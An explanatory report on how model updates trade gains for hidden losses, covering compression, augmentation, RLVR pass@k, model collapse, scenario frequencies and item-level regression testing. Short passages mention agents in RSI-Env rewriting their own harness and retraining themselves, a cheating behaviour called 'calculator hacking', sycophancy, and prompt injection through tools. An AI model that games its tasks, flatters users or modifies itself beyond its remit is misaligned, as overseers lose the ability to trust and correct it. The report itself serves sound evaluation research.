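Studies from 2026 disagree about whether compression removes rare facts first. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning and quantization. They counted how often each country and its capital appear together in a large body of training text. Among the capitals a model knew before the damage, those with higher counts tended to survive more of it, with a median correlation of 0.42. Science questions showed a similar pattern. When the answer was a code given in the prompt, so the model didn't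 have to recall it, frequency barely mattered.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, report the opposite across three models and 11 compression methods. Moderate compression preserved popular and obscure knowledge at similar rates, and harsher compression removed a larger share of the popular knowledge than of the obscure knowledge. The models often remained confident in their newly wrong answers.

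The two studies define rarity differently: Wu and colleagues grouped questions by the popularity of the thing asked about, while Wang and Bagci counted how common the answer is. When Wang and Bagci separated the two measures for questions about capitals, the frequency of the capital predicted whether a correct answer survived compression, but the frequency of the country did not. A compressed model may therefore still correctly answer a question about an obscure person if the answer is "London". This plausibly reconciles the two studies, though the evidence comes from one kind of fact. Wang and Bagci also found that rarity mattered less than the task or the required answer format, and their results did not extend to long answers.

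The damage also depends heavily on the model. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether heavily quantized models could still define words. For the small model LFM2.5-1.2B, success on rare words fell by 49%, while the 7.6% fall on common words was not statistically significant. Gemma-2-9B lost nothing on either, and Phi-3.5 collapsed on both.

All of these experiments concern facts or pictures that are rare or unusual in the data, and none measured scenarios that rarely come up in use. They are a reason to test a compressed model on emergencies, but they don't provide an estimate of how much worse it is likely to do.

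### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as random crops of photographs. It usually raises an image classifier's average accuracy. But *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier researchers found accuracy losses of as much as 20% in individual ImageNet classes when the crops were aggressive.

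Kirichenko and colleagues found that much of this loss came from the labels. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, but each photograph has only one accepted label. When they accepted every plausible label, the average loss in the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from 5% to 1%. With the original labels, accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% to 47%, but with the better labels it was highest under the strongest augmentation.

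The remaining losses came from overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the classifier learns to call pictures of wheels cars. The remedy is to crop cars less tightly. Earlier researchers had changed the augmentation of the classes that lost accuracy, which did not help. Changing the augmentation of the classes that caused the confusion improved accuracy on the affected group by 2.5%.

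Wheels are not rare, so this is a case of interference between similar classes. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, argue that the problem is not limited to augmentation. Standard training aims for the highest average accuracy over classes, and that average can be the same whether all classes improve slightly or some improve greatly while others decline. A class can therefore lose accuracy even when all classes are weighted equally.

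### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model generates several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on some problems while it loses the ability to solve others.

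They measure the range of solvable problems with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training reduces the rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%. First-try success on the problem falls by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy score would hardly change.

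Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also found that trained models lost more solvable questions than they gained, but the net loss was small. In six comparisons, the trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions the base model could solve. On a puzzle about counting legs, training raised first-try success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%.

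These losses occur partly because training uses only a few attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 92% of cases (0.99⁸), leaving no correct answer to reinforce. Zhou (2026) found in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the losses concentrate on such problems, which the model can solve but rarely does.

Most of the training goes to problems that the model can already solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem cannot widen the range of problems the model can solve, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average first-try success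 on two tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model never solved became solvable, but more stopped being solvable.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested how reliable the evidence of shrinkage is. Under the answer-length limits used in earlier studies, none of nine public models showed a reliable reversal after correction for multiple comparisons. Short limits can distort the result because they cut off more of the base models' answers. Yang then allowed much longer answers on 1,060 new competition problems. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models gained 7.6 and 11.4 points on the first try and lost about 2 points at 128 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models also gained on the first try but showed no reliable loss at any number of attempts up to 128.

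The losses Yang did find came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two mathematics competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The success rate collapsed in this way on about 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, usually because the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, even though results on hard problems improved on average.

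In other experiments, the range widened after training. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained to write formal specifications for programs could solve 33 problems within 256 attempts only after reinforcement learning, and one only before it. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that training brought success to about 10% on mazes that the base model failed even in 512 attempts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early training narrows the range and prolonged training can widen it. But longer training is not enough by itself, since the range kept shrinking in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The method therefore does not consistently narrow or widen the range.

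This debate concerns solutions that are rare among a model's attempts. Someone who asks about chest pain needs a good answer on the first try, and a lower pass@256 mostly affects people who can generate many answers and check them. But if a model goes from solving a problem in 14 of 128 attempts to solving it in none, everyone with that problem is worse off, and a ten-point rise in the average will not reveal the loss.

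### Training on generated data

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Rare cases can then disappear through sampling alone, even when the models have enough capacity. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 examples with a model that exactly reproduces the mix in the worked example. On average, one of them will concern an emergency, but the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A successor trained only on a set without emergencies has no examples of them to learn from.

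The risk grows if each model generates the training data for the next. If every model copies the frequencies in its training set perfectly, the chance that emergencies have vanished is about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. Once they are gone, they cannot return without outside data. Researchers call this kind of cumulative degradation model collapse.

A larger sample protects emergencies as a group but not the rarest conditions within them. In a million generated examples, a condition that occurs once in a million requests is as likely to be lost as emergencies were in a thousand. Developers who keep only the most typical or most highly rated outputs may lose rare cases faster than this calculation implies. Mixing in enough real data avoids the cumulative loss, so the danger comes from replacing real data with generated text rather than adding to it.

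### Changes aimed at one ability

An update can also damage common abilities. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents up to 30 hours to improve an AI system, which in some runs was the agent itself. An agent could retrain the system's model or rewrite its harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools. In one run, an agent had to improve its own use of knowledge while preserving its other capabilities. It rewrote its harness, then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them.

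| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (practical computer tasks) | 12.4% | 5.6% |

The drop on GPQA Diamond is about 24 of its 198 questions, which is hard to dismiss as noise. The drop on Terminal-Bench is only six tasks, from 11 solved to 5. The harness and the model both changed, so it is unclear from the results which one caused the losses.

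Qu and colleagues report 12 runs in which the agents received no benchmark scores. Every run ended with a lower score on at least one of the four tests, though some of the drops are small enough to be chance. Ten of the runs left the model's parameters unchanged, so their losses can't be due to a shortage of capacity in the model. New instructions or tools that help with one kind of task can get in the way of another. In a separate run, the system received SimpleQA scores and tried to raise them, but its score still fell, to 65.6%.

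Answering science questions and doing computer tasks were abilities the run did not target, rather than rare scenarios, and both got worse despite the instruction to preserve them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a commercial example of neglect. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing. Futurism quotes him explaining that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he described this as a trade-off of resources and expected later versions to write better. A shortage of the developer's time and attention is not evidence that a model cannot be good at both coding and prose. Because writing is one of the most common uses of a chatbot, the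 problem affected everyday use, as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update did, and frequency weights would have made it more visible.

### Evidence that abilities improve together

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which suggests that not every gain brings a hidden loss like the ones in these cases. Sharma and Nadela's finding that subject labels explained little of the variation in models' answers fits that view. In the knowledge run of RSI-Env, mathematics improved by 13 points although nobody had asked for it.

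In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions from six datasets. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the examples, the added noise or the randomness of the model's output. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Across models and datasets, average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were robust on 81% to 94% of questions.

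Some of this relationship is automatic, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the film-review result with the result expected by chance at the same accuracy, which was only 33% to 54%. But their calculation treats the 24 answers to a question as independent, and an easy question tends to be easy in every wording, so the chance figure is easy to exceed. The study also concerns variants of the same question, so it gives no direct evidence about questions from a rare scenario.

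The general correlation is still a sensible starting point. If a developer replaces a model with a larger, better-trained one, the new model will probably do better in most scenarios, including most rare ones. The correlation is a weaker guide to a narrow update, because it comes mainly from large differences between models, and two adjacent versions share most of their training.

### When a trade is forced

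A trade is forced if no available version of the model could have the gain without the loss. This can happen when the model has no spare capacity, as in the knapsack argument, so new knowledge has to displace old. Heavy compression comes closest to that condition. Hooker and colleagues found that compression affected a smaller share of classes on a simple ten-class dataset than on ImageNet, and they suspect that the classifier for the simpler dataset had capacity to spare.

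A trade-off can also arise because the model lacks the information to tell two cases apart. If a short message about chest discomfort fits both heartburn and a heart attack, a model that must answer at once has to give both patients the same advice. More urgent advice helps the patient having a heart attack but inconveniences the one with heartburn, and extra capacity would not change that. A model that can ask a follow-up question may avoid the trade-off.

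*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on checkable answers also forces a trade-off, in which every first-try gain reduces success at large numbers of attempts. The argument applies to an idealised model in which training only shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies, and real training may not be limited in this way. The *AuXSpec* model outperformed its starting point at every number of attempts up to 256, and one of the 7-billion-parameter models in Yang's test did so up to 128. The starting models might still do better with more attempts, but few users would make that many.

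Many losses are avoidable results of how the developer trained the model. Zhou's modified training method beat standard reinforcement learning both on the first try and over many attempts, which would be impossible if the standard method's trade between the two were unavoidable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

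A developer can't tell from the success rates in the worked example whether the 35-point loss in emergencies was unavoidable. They can look for evidence by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If an earlier checkpoint has most of the everyday gain and little of the emergency loss, the trade was avoidable. Chen and colleagues had such a checkpoint. After five passes through the data, their model's first-try score was 0.4 points below its final value, and its pass@256 was 4.6 points higher than at the end.

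## Listing the scenarios and estimating how often each occurs

If medical emergencies aren't on the list of scenarios to test, a developer won't notice that the changed model handles them worse. Nobody can list every scenario for a general-purpose model, but usage records, known incidents, experts on harm and automated searches for failures each add scenarios that the others miss.

### Drawing up the list

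To learn what people actually ask, the developer takes a random sample of recorded conversations, sorts them by topic, usually with an AI model, and reads some from each group. The list depends on which records the sample covers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, other companies' software built on the models, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A list based on those records could miss scenarios such as a law firm's work or a patient sending a photograph of a rash.

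Incident reports add situations that a random sample is likely to miss. If something happens once in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no example of it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the model wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant or making a backup. One such case is enough to put "ambiguous requests to delete something" on the list, but it doesn't show how often they occur, because most failures go unreported.

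Experts can name dangerous situations before anyone reports an incident. An emergency doctor can list poisonings and strokes that barely appear in the records, and can explain which details change the right advice. This knowledge also helps in deciding how to divide a scenario. For example, ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but often underestimated severe asthma, so a single score for emergencies would be misleading.

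### Groups that nobody labelled

A loss can also affect only part of a listed scenario. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) showed this early on in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently.

One of their examples was a classifier that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and about 80% of the positive test images showed one. The researchers measured the chance that the classifier would give a random image with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random image without one. This was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The classifier was worse on patients who had not yet had a drain, for whom a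 correct diagnosis matters most.

The researchers looked for such groups in three ways. Experts listed and labelled likely subgroups in advance, a reviewer searched the errors for patterns, and an algorithm clustered similar images.

An update to a language model can cause losses that fall mostly on one kind of input. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) compared five GPT-3.5 models on 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, which the models had to classify as toxic or non-toxic. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the regressions, or new errors after an update. This made a toxic discussion about twelve times as likely as a non-toxic one to produce a regression. One possible reason is that some updates made the models less likely to call anything toxic, which would cause new errors only on toxic discussions. Ma and colleagues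 could locate these losses because earlier researchers had labelled the discussions.

Ordinary conversations have no such labels, so Sheahan uses AI models to search for failures:

1. AI judges read past conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. The judges consider whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence.
3. AI models cluster the diagnoses by theme.
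4. They summarise each cluster, so that people can see which kinds of failure recur.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The summaries also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, although nobody had told the judges what to look for. But the search depends on users reacting. Someone who receives false reassurance about chest pain may thank the model and leave, so some of the most harmful failures are especially hard to find this way.

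The search also can't begin until people have used the new version. Williams and colleagues avoid this delay with deployment simulation. They take real conversations with the old version, stop each one after a user's message, and have the new version write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of failure in those replies. They found that such an audit would have caught a form of cheating they call calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before the model's release.

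### How finely to divide the scenarios

Broadly defined scenarios can hide losses. Suppose someone had grouped the medical emergencies in the worked example with specialist questions. The combined scenario would cover 50,000 requests per million. The old version would succeed on 80.3% of them and the new version on 79.6%, so the 35-point loss on medical emergencies would appear as a loss of only 0.7 points.

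OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on HealthBench, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.2. These overall scores are close, but the detailed criteria showed that GPT-5.4 asked for background information much less often. It was more precise when the conversation already contained enough information and worse at asking for details when some might be missing. Someone who describes a symptom in one short message probably needs the model to ask for those details.

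Narrow scenarios have the opposite problem of leaving too few items in each. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive OpenAI models 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, and repeated each question 50 times. Overall accuracy rose by 2.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the change varied widely by field.

| Field | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
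|---|---|---|
| Science | 180 | +0.6 |
| Engineering | 135 | +3.8 |
| Medicine | 57 | −3.2 |
| Law | 6 | +24.0 |
| Military science | 4 | −27.5 |

The two largest changes are in the two smallest fields. Asking each of the four military questions 50 times gives a precise score for those questions, but the field's score still falls by 25 points if a model goes from always answering one of them correctly to never doing so. The loss in medicine is equivalent to fewer than two questions, and the score rose by 6.2 points with the next update, to GPT-5.6 Sol.

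A sensible rule is to split a scenario when its parts need different abilities or when failures in them do different amounts of harm. The number of test items for each scenario need not be proportional to how often it occurs. A developer can write 500 emergency items and still give emergencies a weight of 0.1% when estimating overall success. A rare scenario needs more items if the test has to detect a smaller failure rate. When a search through many groups finds one that looks worse, the developer should check it on new items, since some groups will look worse by chance.

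### Estimating the frequencies

You can estimate how often each scenario occurs by having a classifier label a large sample of requests and counting the labels, but for rare scenarios the false positives can outnumber the real cases. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of the emergencies in the worked example and 1% of everything else. In a million requests, it flags 900 real emergencies and 9,990 other requests. The estimated frequency is then 1.09%, almost eleven times the true 0.1%.

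People can correct the estimate by reading a random sample of the flagged requests. In this case they would find that about 8.3% are real emergencies, and

frequency = share flagged × share of flagged requests that are real ÷ share of real cases flagged

which gives 1.089% × 0.0826 ÷ 0.9 = 0.1%. The last term is the hardest to measure, because someone has to find the emergencies that the classifier missed.

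An error of this size would not change which version in the worked example has the higher overall success rate. The two would tie only if emergencies made up about 5.1% of requests, with the increase coming from everyday questions. But if emergencies made up 1% of requests, the number of additional failed emergencies per million requests would rise from 350 to 3,500. The frequency therefore matters much more for estimating harm than for comparing overall success rates.

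Frequencies also depend on whether the developer counts requests, conversations or people. If it counts requests, one person who sends 1,000 programming requests counts as much as 1,000 people who ask one question each. Figures for typical users can hide such heavy users, and OpenAI had a problem of this kind in July 2026. Xu and Wu report that, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, the team had focused on average and median usage before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol and missed cases far from the typical user, where usage was substantially higher.

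Xu and Wu mention this while discussing what aggregate benchmark scores conceal. They trace it to a post on X on 29 July about usage quotas, so the statement was about the amount of usage, not the accuracy of the model's answers. Earlier that month, Sottiaux had temporarily lifted a five-hour usage limit for some subscribers and responded to concerns about excessive usage, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026). The episode shows how averages can mislead a team about its users, but it is not evidence that Sol lost accuracy in rare situations.

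### Tests that use real requests

Real requests are not necessarily representative. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.4 both on difficult cases that its existing models had not handled ideally and on a broadly representative sample of recent GPT-5.2 conversations, replayed with the new model. From the representative sample, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without other safeguards, which leaves 466 violations per million outputs.

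Tests built from past failures tend to favour the new version because they leave out the cases that the old version handled. In the worked example, the old version fails in 50 of every 1,000 emergencies and the new version fails in 400. If a test contains only the old version's 50 failures and the new version succeeds in 20 of them, the success rate on the test rises from 0% to 40%. The test leaves out the new version's other 370 failures, all in emergencies that the old version handled.

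Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor in conversations where users had flagged errors. If most of those errors came from older models, the test mainly measures how well old mistakes were fixed and is likely to miss new ones.

A representative replay can reveal both the scenarios and how often each occurs. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in successive GPT-5 models. Where the real rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's difficult prompts also covered, the replay's predictions were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

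Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, when the true rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not accurately reproduce the model's tools and surroundings. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the slightly outdated mix of conversations caused comparatively little error.

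Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. In the same study, forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, were weaker but still informative.

### Why frequencies move

People change how they use a model as they get to know it. Six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work, according to OpenAI figures reported in Thubron's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices*. Some of that growth may appear only because people who find little use for ChatGPT leave.

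Users also adapt their wording to the model. When Ma and colleagues tested prompts for classifying online comments, detailed instructions worked best on most of the older models. On the newest model, a simple prompt with two examples beat them by 8.7 percentage points. Replaying old conversations, whose wording suited the old version, may therefore underestimate how well the new version will do once people adjust. The records can also be biased in the other direction, because people who get bad answers in a scenario may stop asking, which removes later failures.

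Changes in the market can be more abrupt. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, which makes it affordable for large jobs. A contract with a hospital could multiply the number of medical requests within a week. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in use than when the next model arrived, though updates to the models' instructions may partly explain this. They now think the most recent conversations may be a better basis for forecasts than a longer history.

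Attacks are the hardest scenarios to assign a frequency, because attackers choose their inputs. Someone who finds a message that makes a model fail can send it thousands of times, so its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads through a tool. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 resisted such attacks better than its predecessor when they came through email but slightly worse when they came through function calls, which let a model operate other software. An average over the two could show an improvement, but an attacker with access to both channels can use the one with the weaker defence. Developers should therefore list attacks separately and focus on the weakest defence.

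### When a changing mix reverses the result

A worse model can look better than the one it replaces if the frequencies of the scenarios shift at the same time. For example, a service that handles simple and difficult requests might receive a larger share of simple ones when the new version arrives.

| Version | Simple requests | Difficult requests | Mix of simple and difficult | Overall success |
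|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 50% | 50% and 50% | 70% |
| New | 88% | 45% | 80% and 20% | 79.4% |

The new version is worse in both scenarios, yet the overall success rate rises by 9.4 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With the old mix of requests, changing the model would have lowered the rate by 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 points. The shift towards simple requests then added 0.3 × 88 − 0.3 × 45 = 12.9 points. If the developer had kept the old version, it would have scored 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% on the new mix.

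Comparing the versions scenario by scenario reveals the reversal in this case, but differences in the mix of requests can also mislead within a scenario. If last year's difficult requests were harder than this year's, the new version could score higher on difficult requests without being better at them. Giving both versions the same requests removes that effect too.

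## Comparing the two versions item by item

When both versions answer the same items, each item has one of four outcomes: both versions succeed, both fail, the new version fixes an old failure, or it breaks an old success. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) uses these outcomes to judge replacements for a search tool. A broken item is called a negative flip. The average success rate changes by the share of items fixed minus the share broken, so a small change can hide many flips in both directions.

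In the worked example, the new version raises success on everyday questions from 90% to 92%. It could do that by fixing 2% of them and breaking none, or by fixing 10% and breaking 8%. The success rates allow only a range:

| Scenario | Change in success (points) | Share of requests broken | Requests broken per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | +2 | 0% to 8% | 0 to 76,000 |
| Specialist questions | 0 | 0% to 20% | 0 to 9,800 |
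| Medical emergencies | −35 | 35% to 40% | 350 to 400 |

Out of every million requests, the new version fails on between 350 and 86,200 that the old version handled correctly, and at most 400 of these negative flips are emergencies. The total number of negative flips is therefore almost useless for judging emergencies unless it is split by scenario.

### The negative flip rate

The negative flip rate is the share of items that are negative flips, but researchers divide by different totals. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, as do Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* Irankhah and Arif divide only by the items that the old version got right, and so does *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one of Irankhah and Arif's tests, on financial questions, a new search tool failed on 28 of the 306 questions that the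 old tool had handled. That is 9.2% of the old successes but only 4.3% of all 648 questions. The conversion is

rate among old successes = rate among all items ÷ old success rate

so the two rates differ most when the old version was weak.

Yan and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 for image classifiers. They trained the same network twice from different random starting values. Each copy was right on 78.3% of the images, but the two differed on 10.4%, or about 5.2% negative flips if the differences were evenly split. Xie and colleagues applied the measure to language tasks a year later. Retraining the language model BERT with a new random seed caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items across four tasks. On one of those tasks, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of items. *MUSCLE* (2024) also reports negative flips in updates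 of newer language models, and more of them when the overall gain was small.

Retraining a model normally causes some negative flips, and so does compressing it. A negative flip rate above zero is therefore not by itself a reason to reject a version.

### Why one run per item is not enough

Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same version can succeed on an item in one run and fail in the next. With one run of each version,

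chance of an apparent negative flip = old chance of success × (1 − new chance of success)

If both versions have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, comparing one answer from each will show a negative flip (the old version right, the new one wrong) 25% of the time, even though nothing has changed. That figure rises to only 36% for an item whose chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60%.

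Xu and Wu compared their 50 runs per item with a single random run of each version. The 50 runs revealed 202 reliable losses. The single runs showed 87 of these as negative flips and 10 as gains, and missed the other 105. They also showed 88 negative flips on items with no reliable loss.

Developers can make many models always choose the most likely word, which removes most of the randomness. But if the chance of success on an item falls from 95% to 55% between versions, the new version's most likely answer may still be right, even though people using the ordinary random setting see many more failures.

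Randomness doesn't explain every flip. When Ma and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 models 20 times on each item, 63.8% of the regressions were on items where the answers all agreed.

### A procedure for finding real changes

The following procedure is close to the one Xu and Wu used:

1. Choose the items, label each with its scenario, and fix the prompts, settings and grading rules before seeing any results.
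2. Run both versions several times on every item, in random order and over the same period.
3. Estimate each version's chance of success on each item as successes divided by runs.
4. Test whether the two versions' results on the item differ by more than chance would explain.
5. Correct for the number of items tested.
6. Count only changes larger than a minimum size chosen in advance.
7. Shuffle the version labels and repeat steps 3 to 6 to see how many changes appear when there is no real difference.

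For step 4, Xu and Wu use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a result at least this uneven if both versions had the same chance of success. For a fall from 9 successes in 10 runs to 5 in 10, that probability is 14%, so the fall could easily be luck. For the same fall over 50 runs, from 45 successes to 25, it is about 1 in 50,000. With only one run of each version, no difference can be statistically significant.

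Testing many items produces false alarms, so step 5 uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method to keep their expected share of the flagged items to at most 5%. The method ranks the items from smallest probability to largest, then finds the last item whose probability is at most 5% × its rank ÷ the number of items. It flags that item and all those ranked before it as changed. With 500 items, the limit is 0.01% for the first item and 0.5% for the fiftieth.

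The minimum size matters because, with enough runs, even a one-point change becomes statistically significant. Xu and Wu require a change of at least 20 points. That minimum can hide a loss that is moderate but widespread. If every emergency item fell by 15 points, no single item would count as worse. The average change in each scenario therefore needs its own test.

That test should also use the differences on individual items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the gain in precision comes from removing the difficulty that both versions share:

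variance of the average difference = (variance of old scores + variance of new scores − 2 × covariance) ÷ number of items

The covariance is large when both versions tend to fail on the same items. Suppose each version answers the same 1,000 everyday questions once, and the new version fixes 4% of the answers and breaks 2%. The standard error of the two-point gain is then 0.77 points. If the two versions had answered different questions, the standard error would have been 1.28 points, and the gain would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

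For the shuffle in step 7, Xu and Wu pool each item's 100 results, randomly assign 50 to each version, and rerun the whole classification, repeating this 1,000 times. If the shuffled data often contain as many changed items as the real data, the real changes are not evidence that the versions differ.

All these results depend on the prompt as well as the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. On the same passages, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. A business that would rewrite its prompt for the new version should test each version with the prompt it would use for that version.

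### Results for three OpenAI models

Xu and Wu applied their procedure to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026. They used 900 items: the 500 SuperGPQA knowledge questions, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They ran each model 50 times on each item, collecting 135,000 answers.

| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
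|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

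All nine comparisons show both reliable gains and reliable losses. In mathematics, where the average gain was largest at 7.3 points, GPT-5.5 still solves six out of 100 problems much less often than GPT-5.4 did. Run-to-run randomness is not a plausible explanation for these changes, because at least 95% of the shuffles in every comparison produced no reliable changes.

The exact shares depend on the minimum size of change counted and on the baseline. In the first update, the share of mathematics problems on which the model got worse falls from 6% to 3% when the minimum rises from 20 to 25 points. Sol is reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 15% of the mathematics problems but worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5%, partly because some of the losses reverse gains GPT-5.5 had made over GPT-5.4.

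Ordinary use probably contains a smaller share of changed items. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often had an intermediate chance of success, because an item that every version always gets right cannot reveal a change. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, after finding only 2 items with an intermediate chance of success in a sample of 30. They ran the three models one after another rather than in mixed order, so a change in OpenAI's service during those two weeks could have contributed to the differences.

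### Strict and loose scoring

Whether an item counts as broken also depends on the grading rule. IFBench grades every answer twice, once exactly as the model wrote it (strict scoring) and again after removing some surface formatting (loose scoring). From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under loose scoring.

The strict losses came mostly from formatting errors. Among 15,000 answers from each model, those that failed only because of formatting rose from 771 to 1,352, while other wrong answers barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534. Software that reads the model's output may break on the extra formatting errors, but a person may not notice them. A developer whose model serves both software and people should report both the strict score and the score that ignores formatting.

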